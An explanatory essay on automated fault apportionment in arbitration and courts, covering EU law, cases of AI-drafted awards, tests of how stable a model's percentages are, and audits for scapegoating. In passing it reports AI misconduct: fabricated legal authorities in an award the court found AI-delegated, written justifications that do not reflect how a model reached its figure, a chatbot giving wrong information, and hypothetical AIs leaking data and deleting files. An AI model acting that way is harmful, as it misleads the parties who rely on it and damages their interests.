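The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is used to help a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or to do similar work in alternative dispute resolution, which covers arbitration and mediation. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a system that drafts judgments as high-risk, even for small claims, but not one that only transcribes hearings.

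In alternative dispute resolution, the classification applies only if the outcome has legal effects. It therefore covers an AI system that helps an arbitrator draft a binding award, but not one that helps produce a recommendation the parties can reject. The outcome need only bind one side, such as the trader in a consumer dispute. An insurer's own fault-ratio tool probably falls outside the classification, because the insurer is not an impartial body resolving the dispute.

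The main duties for these systems, such as keeping records and allowing human oversight, do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out another right under the Act, the right to an explanation. It covers decisions that rely on the output of a high-risk system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and in the affected person's view harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The "main elements" are probably the facts that mattered and their rough importance, so the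 organisation probably wouldn't have to justify every percentage point.

The postponement left this right's start date at 2 August 2026, as given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed to December 2027, so it is unclear whether anybody can rely on the right before then.

The 2025 amendments to the directive on consumer disputes, which member states must write into national law, will require dispute bodies to tell the parties when they use automated means to help decide a case. Either party can then ask for a human to review the outcome.

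Data protection law already requires more detail about some automated decisions. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its ruling, the firm had to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. The court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, and held that handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, the firm must show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

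The words "actually applied" create a problem for language models, because a model's written justification doesn't describe the procedure that produced a figure if the model reached that figure some other way. It is safer for the organisation to change the facts, rerun the case and report the result. It could tell the driver that the share fell from 60 to 43 percent when the van was only slightly over the limit and the driver hadn't noticed. This right protects people, not companies, so the operator couldn't use it. It also may not apply when a human arbitrator genuinely makes the decision.

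### Challenges to awards written with AI

John LaPaglia lost an arbitration against the video-game company Valve and asked a California court to cancel the award, arguing that the arbitrator had handed his job to AI. The parties' agreement called for a neutral arbitrator and a written statement of reasons. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), LaPaglia pointed to claims in the award that were not in the evidence, including one about horror elements in the children's game Roblox. His lawyer's clerk had also asked ChatGPT about a paragraph of the award, and it answered that the paragraph was probably AI-generated.

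That answer is weak evidence, since a language model can't reliably tell who wrote a paragraph. The unsupported facts are better evidence of a problem, but a careless person could have added them. The court dismissed the case in December 2025 because too little money was at stake for federal court, so it never decided whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would matter. American courts can cancel awards only on narrow grounds. David Horton, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), doubts that one invented citation would be enough.

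In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court cancelled an arbitration award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The arbitrator had rejected a care home's claim against a health authority for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars because the home had missed a deadline. The judge found that every legal authority the arbitrator relied on was fictitious. He concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated the decision to AI, and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind.

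The ruling does not ban AI. Arbitrators may use research assistants and help with translation or citations, and an award might survive if AI played only a minor part in it. But parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. The judge also cited an earlier observation that people often discover a decision is wrong only when they try to write down the reasons. An arbitrator who uses a model to write the reasons loses that check, and the model's writing may not replace it if the answer was fixed before the writing began.

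Under Quebec law, a court can't cancel an award just because it is wrong, or even "legally tenuous". A driver who thought an arbitrator should have chosen 60 percent instead of 65 would therefore have no case, but might have one if they could show that a model had made the decision. The objection that a model decided is probably weaker if the parties agreed in advance to an AI draft, as they do with the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. That agreement may not protect an award that the human arbitrator signed without reading.

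Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI when an award contains no invented sources. A saved copy of the draft and the arbitrator's changes would help, but the arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret may prevent the parties from seeing them.

### Testing whether the figure is stable

The Quebec judge described computer programs as too rigid for decisions that involve discretion. Language models can have the opposite problem and give different percentages for the same case. Because a court may be unable to correct a badly chosen percentage later, the organisation running the system should measure this variation before it issues a decision:

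1. Run the case several times without changing anything.
2. Reword the facts without changing their meaning, and run it again.
3. Change details that shouldn't matter, such as names, the van's colour and the order of the parties' statements.
4. Report the lowest, highest and average shares.
5. If the range crosses a bar, send the case to a human.
6. Otherwise, round the average to a precision that the range supports.

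Rewording matters because some systems can be set to always give the same output for identical input. Such a system would look perfectly stable in the first step even if a different word order changed its answer by ten points.

Suppose a cyclist with a loss of 100,000 has a claim against one driver, and five runs give the following shares for the cyclist.

| Version of the case | Cyclist's share | Award with no bar | Award with a 50 or 51 percent bar |
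|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 51,000 | 51,000 |
| Original, run again | 47% | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| Facts reworded | 52% | 48,000 | 0 |
| Statements in reverse order | 44% | 56,000 | 56,000 |
| Names and van colour changed | 55% | 45,000 | 0 |

The runs average 49.4 percent, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) of about 4.3 points. That supports rounding to the nearest five points at best. With no bar, the adjudicator could report a share of about 50 percent, with a range of 44 to 55, and award 50,000.

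With either bar, the case should go to a human, because the cyclist recovers about half the loss in three runs and nothing in the other two. The system needs to check for this split before it rounds the percentages. Under a 50 percent bar, a cyclist who is 49.4 percent at fault collects 50,600, but one who is 50 percent at fault collects nothing, so rounding 49.4 up to 50 would defeat the claim.

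The runs also differ on who was more at fault. Three assign more blame to the driver and two to the cyclist, so the adjudicator can't give a stable reason even on that basic point. If the five shares had been 24, 27, 29, 32 and 35 percent, the spread would have been just as wide, but every run would have assigned more blame to the driver. The adjudicator could then report about 30 percent and award 70,000 under any of these rules.

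Running the case more often is no substitute for human review, because it only measures the model's average more precisely. If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, about 200 runs would show with 95 percent confidence that the model's long-run average was below 50. They wouldn't show that 49.4 percent was a better judgement than 52, since reasonable judges can differ by much more than that.

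Extra runs are more useful for finding cases that need a human. If a model puts the cyclist above the bar in one run out of ten, five runs will miss this 59 percent of the time and 20 runs will miss it 12 percent. Five runs may be enough when every share is far from a bar, but a case needs more if any share is within about ten points of a bar.

Finding out what caused a difference also requires more runs. The 55 percent share came from the version with different names and a different van colour, which might suggest prejudice, but one run can't distinguish prejudice from chance. With a standard deviation of 4.3 points, reliably detecting a five-point effect takes about a dozen runs of each version.

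A stable figure can still be wrong. A fault chart gives the same answer every time, and a model trained on machine-made labels can consistently repeat the errors in those labels. The procedure shows only how much of a percentage depends on the wording of the case and on chance.

The human reviewer should decide who was more at fault before seeing the model's average, because that number could influence the decision. Organisations should also expect to need many reviewers. In Best and Donohue's data from states with a 51 percent bar, about 40 percent of jury findings put the claimant's share between 40 and 50 percent. If a system's cases were similar and its runs varied this much, many of the cases would need a human decision.

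## Checking for scapegoats and for blame that nobody bears

A system can give the same percentages on every run and still blame the wrong party. Scapegoating means giving a party more blame than its conduct supports because that party is convenient to blame. The opposite failure is diffusion of responsibility, which spreads or misplaces blame so that no party has enough reason to change. Both can happen in one accident, for example if the van driver takes the blame for a schedule that the operator then keeps.

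### How each criterion invites these failures

An adjudicator that uses the deterrence criterion looks for parties whose behaviour it can change, so it tends to blame large companies that can pay, or the cyclist if nobody else responds to verdicts. A standard of care prevents it from blaming a party that took reasonable care, which would be the civil equivalent of framing an innocent person, but it can still exaggerate the share of blame of a party that was slightly careless.

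An adjudicator that assigns blame by desert looks for somebody who knew about a danger and ignored it, which is usually easier to show for one person than for a company. Suppose a planner at the delivery company worked out the route times from a map, a manager added a bonus for finishing early without checking them, and a safety officer never received the drivers' complaints. Each made a small mistake, and none of them knew that the schedule required speeding, but the driver knew that the van was over the limit. An adjudicator that looks for one person who knew of the danger will put most of the blame on the driver, although the company as a whole had all the information it needed to see that the schedule required speeding.

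Dividing the blame among more parties can also leave nobody with a reason to act. Suppose three companies influence the schedule: the operator, a shop that promises delivery times, and a firm whose software plans the routes. Any one of them could slow the schedule, which would cost it 200 a year and prevent 1,000 in expected losses. If every verdict gives each company a fixed 15 percent of the blame, slowing the schedule would save that company only 150, so none of them does it. Together they bear 45 percent of the blame, although a share just over 20 percent would give a single company enough reason to act.

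### The person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people blame the human operator of an automated system for failures the operator had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. But the operators had to infer the amount of water from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe that started the accident. The operators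 did make the accident worse, so a fair verdict would give them some of the blame, but not the share that belonged to the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was at the wheel to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. American crash investigators gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its safety drivers poorly. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software did not allow for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber criminally. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

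The driver deserved some blame, since watching the road was the whole job. But as a deterrent, a conviction could at most make other safety drivers more attentive. Only Uber could improve the software or put a second person in the car. A criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, so it could not assign the company a percentage of the blame. An automated adjudicator in a civil case can, if someone has given it evidence about the company.

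People don't always blame the human more than the machine. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when the two shared control of a car and both made mistakes. They also cite a study by Franklin and colleagues, in which people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. An auditor therefore can't correct for this bias by subtracting a fixed number of points from the human's share.

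### The Post Office Horizon scandal

From 1999 the British Post Office required the people who ran its branches, called sub-postmasters, to keep their accounts on a computer system named Horizon. Faults in the system made it report shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office made sub-postmasters repay the supposed losses and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in the software had caused false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash convictions.

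Horizon's figures had much the same effect as a finding of guilt, although the system did not decide anyone's guilt. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters had little chance of finding such evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied the software, held the records of its faults. The Post Office also prosecuted most of the cases and was the organisation claiming the money.

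The prosecutions were wrong on desert because they relied on a shortfall as evidence of dishonesty. They were no better as deterrence, since no amount of care by a sub-postmaster could repair the software, and every repayment of an imaginary loss gave the Post Office less reason to look for the fault. Each case looked like one person's dishonesty, but the total was a warning, because hundreds of people with no criminal record had apparently begun stealing after the Post Office installed a new system.

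### A driver, a carmaker and a share that nobody pays

In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67 percent of the blame for a fatal crash to the driver, George McGee, and 33 percent to Tesla. McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. The car had Autopilot, which helps with steering, speed and braking but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

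Reuters (2025) reported that the jury valued the losses at 129 million dollars, of which Tesla owed about 42.6 million. McGee had already settled and was not a defendant, so he will not pay his 67 percent share. Apart from his settlement, the victims bear the other 86.4 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay 200 million in punitive damages.

If the crash had injured McGee instead, the same percentages could have left Tesla paying nothing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most states would bar a driver who was 67 percent at fault from recovering damages, and that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. The bar therefore removes much of Tesla's financial reason to change the design, even when juries consider the company a third to blame.

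The punitive damages might make up for this. Suppose $42.6 million is the right charge for Tesla's part in such a crash. The multiplier principle would then justify a total of $242.6 million if Tesla paid in about 18 percent of similar cases. The jury did not have to reason that way. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

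Tesla's supporters on appeal use both criteria. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues from desert that punitive damages are for outrageous conduct, and that a company that met industry standards and repeatedly warned drivers did not act outrageously. Business groups argue from deterrence in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The victims' lawyers said the car should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, watched the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. The business groups reply that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that extra automatic braking can cause rear-end collisions, and that large awards will discourage companies from adding safety features.

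That reply would matter a lot to an adjudicator using the deterrence criterion, because that criterion must count the crashes a precaution causes as well as those it prevents. But drivers will keep dropping phones whatever a jury decides about McGee, and Tesla can change how thousands of cars respond when a driver drops one.

### Where jurors put an AI system's blame

An AI system is not a legal person, so a court can't give it a share of fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested where the blame goes instead. Each of their 199 mock jurors judged two of four invented cases. The cases involved a cloned voice that helped to fake a kidnapping, an AI system's weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, an AI system that leaked an unpublished manuscript, and one that deleted a business's data.

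In the first of the study's three phases, participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again. In the last phase, participants learned how the law turns percentages of fault into payments and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

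In the first phase, 36 percent of participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. They did this most often in the cases of the leaked manuscript and the deleted data, where the company that deployed the AI had also contributed to the harm. Participants who saw their everyday AI systems as more human-like were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

Three participants who judged the manuscript case each began by assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows what they did once they could no longer blame the AI.

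| What happened to the AI's 15 percent | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim's award on a loss of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer took all of it | 10% | 55% | 35% | 90,000 |
| Everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | 88,000 |
| The victim's and user's shares grew and the deployer's fell | 25% | 30% | 45% | 75,000 |

In 73 percent of the responses that had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share went to the victim, the user or both. That figure includes the proportional response in the second row, which still costs the victim 2,000. After Nguyen and colleagues allowed for proportional growth, 27 percent of responses still moved extra blame to the victim or user.

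The lower figure is better evidence of scapegoating. Someone who increases every share in proportion hasn't changed their mind about who was worse, but the participant in the last row made the victim two and a half times as much at fault without learning anything new about the victim. The higher figure is meaningful only if the deployer should take on all of the AI's blame, which Nguyen and colleagues treat as a reference point, not a settled view.

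They also asked participants whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it, and was able to prevent it. Among parties that had contributed unintentionally, a party with more of the duty and ability got at least as much fault as one with less in 84.0 percent of comparisons, compared with about 58 percent if the shares were shuffled at random. Two parties about whom participants gave the same answers got shares within ten points of each other only 37.3 percent of the time, compared with about 27 percent at random. Jurors' percentages therefore indicate fairly well which party was worse, but they are a poor guide to how much blame similar conduct should attract. A system trained on them would probably have the same strength and weakness.

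The final phase tested whether jurors would change their findings of fault to avoid a cut-off. Participants given a cut-off learned one of four rules. One rule denied compensation to a victim who was at least 50 percent at fault, and another denied it to a victim with any fault. The other two let the victim collect full compensation from the deployer if the deployer's share of the fault reached a threshold, which was 1 percent in one rule and 51 percent in the other. Only 10 of 258 responses crossed the relevant cut-off, nine of them in the victim's favour. Among participants who learned only rules without a cut-off, 3 of 131 crossed one. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, though all four together shifted findings towards the victim by 3.9 percentage points.

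The few who crossed the threshold rarely admitted why. One lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word. Another raised the deployer's share from 10 percent to exactly 51, assuming, with no support in the case, that the deployer had given the user reason to think the manuscript was safe. An auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the money's effect on the shares.

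Best and Donohue found a much larger shift in real verdicts. The participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study had already given their percentages twice before they learned the rule, which may have made them reluctant to change their answers. Many also started well away from a cut-off.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an indivisible harm. If jurors moved the AI's blame to a user with no money, the victim could collect that share from the deployer. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for hazardous substances. The proposal would not help when the blame moves only to the victim, which happened in 24 percent of the responses that had blamed the AI. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that it could burden small AI companies.

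They think jurors are unlikely to invent fault to make a deployer pay, because so few participants crossed the cut-offs. The experiment is weak evidence for that, since participants never learned whether the user could afford to pay. Jurors would be most tempted to blame an innocent company when they knew the victim would otherwise get very little.

### Rules for a party that cannot bear its share

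When a party at fault can't pay, some courts and statutes reallocate its share among the others in proportion to their own. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, an insolvent party's share was 50 percent and the other two parties' shares were 10 and 40 percent. The court kept the ratio between those two, raising their shares to 20 and 80 percent. An equal split of the missing share would have raised them to 35 and 65. Injured people may also have to absorb part of a missing share. In *Ambriz v. Kress*, a California court divided an insolvent defendant's share two to one between an injured driver who was 20 percent at fault and a defendant who was 10 percent at fault.

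Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the whole share of an employee who causes harm at work, even where defendants otherwise owe only their own shares. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury put an employee's share at 19 percent and the employer's at 45 percent. The court added them, and the total of 64 percent put the employer over Pennsylvania's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability. Software that checked each share separately would have wrongly placed the employer below the threshold.

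The choice of rule has a large effect in the van case. Suppose the shares are 60 percent for the driver, 30 for the operator and 10 for the cyclist, and the driver has no money or insurance.

| Rule | Operator pays | Cyclist bears |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Reallocation in proportion | 75,000 | 25,000 |
| Joint and several liability | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Vicarious liability, if the operator employs the driver | 90,000 | 10,000 |

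Now suppose an AI system was driving and the adjudicator would have given it the same 60 percent. If the adjudicator removes the AI and rescales the other shares, the cyclist's share rises from 10 to 25 percent. If it treats the AI like an employee, the cyclist's share stays at 10 percent. The cyclist rode the same way in both cases, so the extra 15,000 is hard to justify under the desert criterion.

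The deterrence criterion gives some support to rescaling. If the shares are fixed and the operator controls the AI's speed, a 75 percent share gives the operator enough reason to slow both the van and the schedule, and a cyclist with a 25 percent share just breaks even by buying a spare light. If the operator bears 90 percent and the cyclist 10, the cyclist doesn't buy one. A standard of care would again remove the conflict.

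An AI system's developer and deployer may also be separate companies. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides responsibility between them by their relative fault. It applies to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law about important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, so it would cover some hiring disputes but not a van crash.

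Dividing fault this way makes it harder for either company to shift the blame onto the other. But if each expects to bear only half of the liability, neither may have enough reason to pay the full cost of a bias test. They could agree in their contract to split the cost, and an auditor should check whether they have.

### Whether blaming an AI system has any use

Giving an AI system a percentage of the blame compensates nobody, but blame can have other uses. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that people have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons might outweigh it. They reject retribution as a reason, partly because blame probably can't harm a system that feels nothing. But developers could use people's complaints to retrain the system or change its priorities. People who blame a self-driving car for putting speed ahead of pedestrians'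 safety also protest that choice and show others what they value. They can do both even if the car doesn't understand them, just as people can condemn slaveholders who died long ago.

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) suggest treating blame as information about what went wrong. Complaints that nobody knows how a system reached its decision indicate a lack of transparency. If people say they couldn't overrule it, the organisation may have given it too much authority. Killoran and Park still insist that responsibility belongs to people and institutions, because blaming the algorithm can shield the engineers and executives whose decisions shaped it.

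Victims may not be satisfied with that. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, warn of a "satisfaction gap" if people want an AI system punished but the law punishes a company or nobody. They cite work by Lima and colleagues in which participants wanted to punish AI systems for causing harm but mostly didn't want them to own anything a court could take away. The participants also doubted that punishment would deter the systems. Companies may welcome the public's willingness to blame software. Air Canada tried to distance itself from wrong information its chatbot had given a customer, but lost the case.

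An automated adjudicator can get most of the benefit by describing the AI's part in its reasons but assigning the AI no percentage of the blame. It could find that the driving software failed to slow for the cyclist, identify who chose its speed settings and who tested it, and then judge whether those people were careful enough. If none of them was careless, the law may still make a company pay through strict liability for a defective product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does this for AI products released from 9 December 2026. Without such a rule, the adjudicator should report that no one was at fault for part of the loss, and not look for someone to blame for it.

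### An audit for misplaced blame

An auditor can test for scapegoating by changing facts about a party that have nothing to do with its conduct. The van's operator could be a family firm with two vans in one version and a listed company with 5,000 in another. The cyclist could write their own statement in one version and a lawyer could write it in another, with the same facts in both. Under the desert criterion, the shares of blame should stay the same. Under the deterrence criterion, an operator's size or wealth could matter if it affects how the operator responds, but the published rule should specify how much. The quality of a party's lawyer should not matter under either criterion.

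Wealth and size need separate tests. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. She found little support for the idea that jurors blame companies simply because they have money. If a system's shares of blame change when a sole trader becomes a company with the same bank balance, the system may have learned that higher standard from past verdicts, and the organisation running it should decide whether to keep that standard.

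These tests need more runs than the stability test. Reliably detecting a two-point bias takes about 73 runs of each version if the variation between runs is the same as in that example. The effort is worthwhile in a widely used system, because two points across 10,000 claims of 100,000 each amounts to 20 million.

The auditor should then remove one party at a time from the list that can receive fault, leave the evidence unchanged, and see who receives that party's share. Suppose the van case starts with 60 percent for the driver, 30 for the operator and 10 for the cyclist. If the auditor removes the operator, rescaling gives the driver 86 percent and the cyclist 14. If the system gives the cyclist 30, it is using the cyclist to fill the gap left by the operator. Better still, the system should keep 30 percent against the absent operator and let the law decide who pays it, as the Florida jury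 did with McGee. As a reverse test, the auditor should split the operator into several companies without changing what anyone did. Their shares should add up to what the single company had.

To check for diffusion, the auditor can list every practicable precaution against a similar accident, along with who controls it, what it costs, and how much that party would save, after insurance, by taking it. If nobody would save more than the precaution costs, the verdict leaves the danger in place. An adjudicator using the deterrence criterion should then reconsider the shares of blame. One using the desert criterion has no reason to change them, but it can report the danger to a regulator or insurer that could require the precaution.

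Some failures are visible only when many cases are examined together. The auditor should compare the average share of blame assigned to each type of party before and after every software change, and investigate if, say, drivers' average share jumps from 40 to 50 percent while the mix of accidents stays the same. If anyone with access to Horizon's fault records had looked at the prosecutions together, the pattern would have been hard to explain by the subpostmasters' dishonesty.

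Finally, before the adjudicator decides its first case, the organisation should name who will answer for the adjudicator's errors. If it names the person who reviews and signs the drafts, that person can easily become a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures they had little control over. A reviewer who has to approve 40 drafts in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If the reviewer misses a flaw in the model, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that workload and chose the model.

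Whoever answers for errors needs the power to suspend the system, reopen cases and pay for corrections. The contract should provide for this, because the law generally protects arbitrators from being sued over honest mistakes. The role should not go to anyone who gains when errors go uncorrected, as the Post Office did.

That person also can't rely on complaints to find the errors. Killoran and Park describe a lawsuit alleging that the American insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm to deny care to elderly patients, knowing that 90 percent of its denials were wrong and that fewer than 1 percent of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies this and says that human reviewers made every decision. Whatever the court decides, a low rate of appeals is poor evidence that decisions are right. It is safer to have people re-decide a random sample of closed cases without seeing the original results.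 If 3 percent of verdicts contained a serious mistake, a sample of 100 would include at least one such verdict about 95 percent of the time. When reviewers find a mistake, the organisation should search for every other case where the same version of the system could have made it, including cases where nobody complained.
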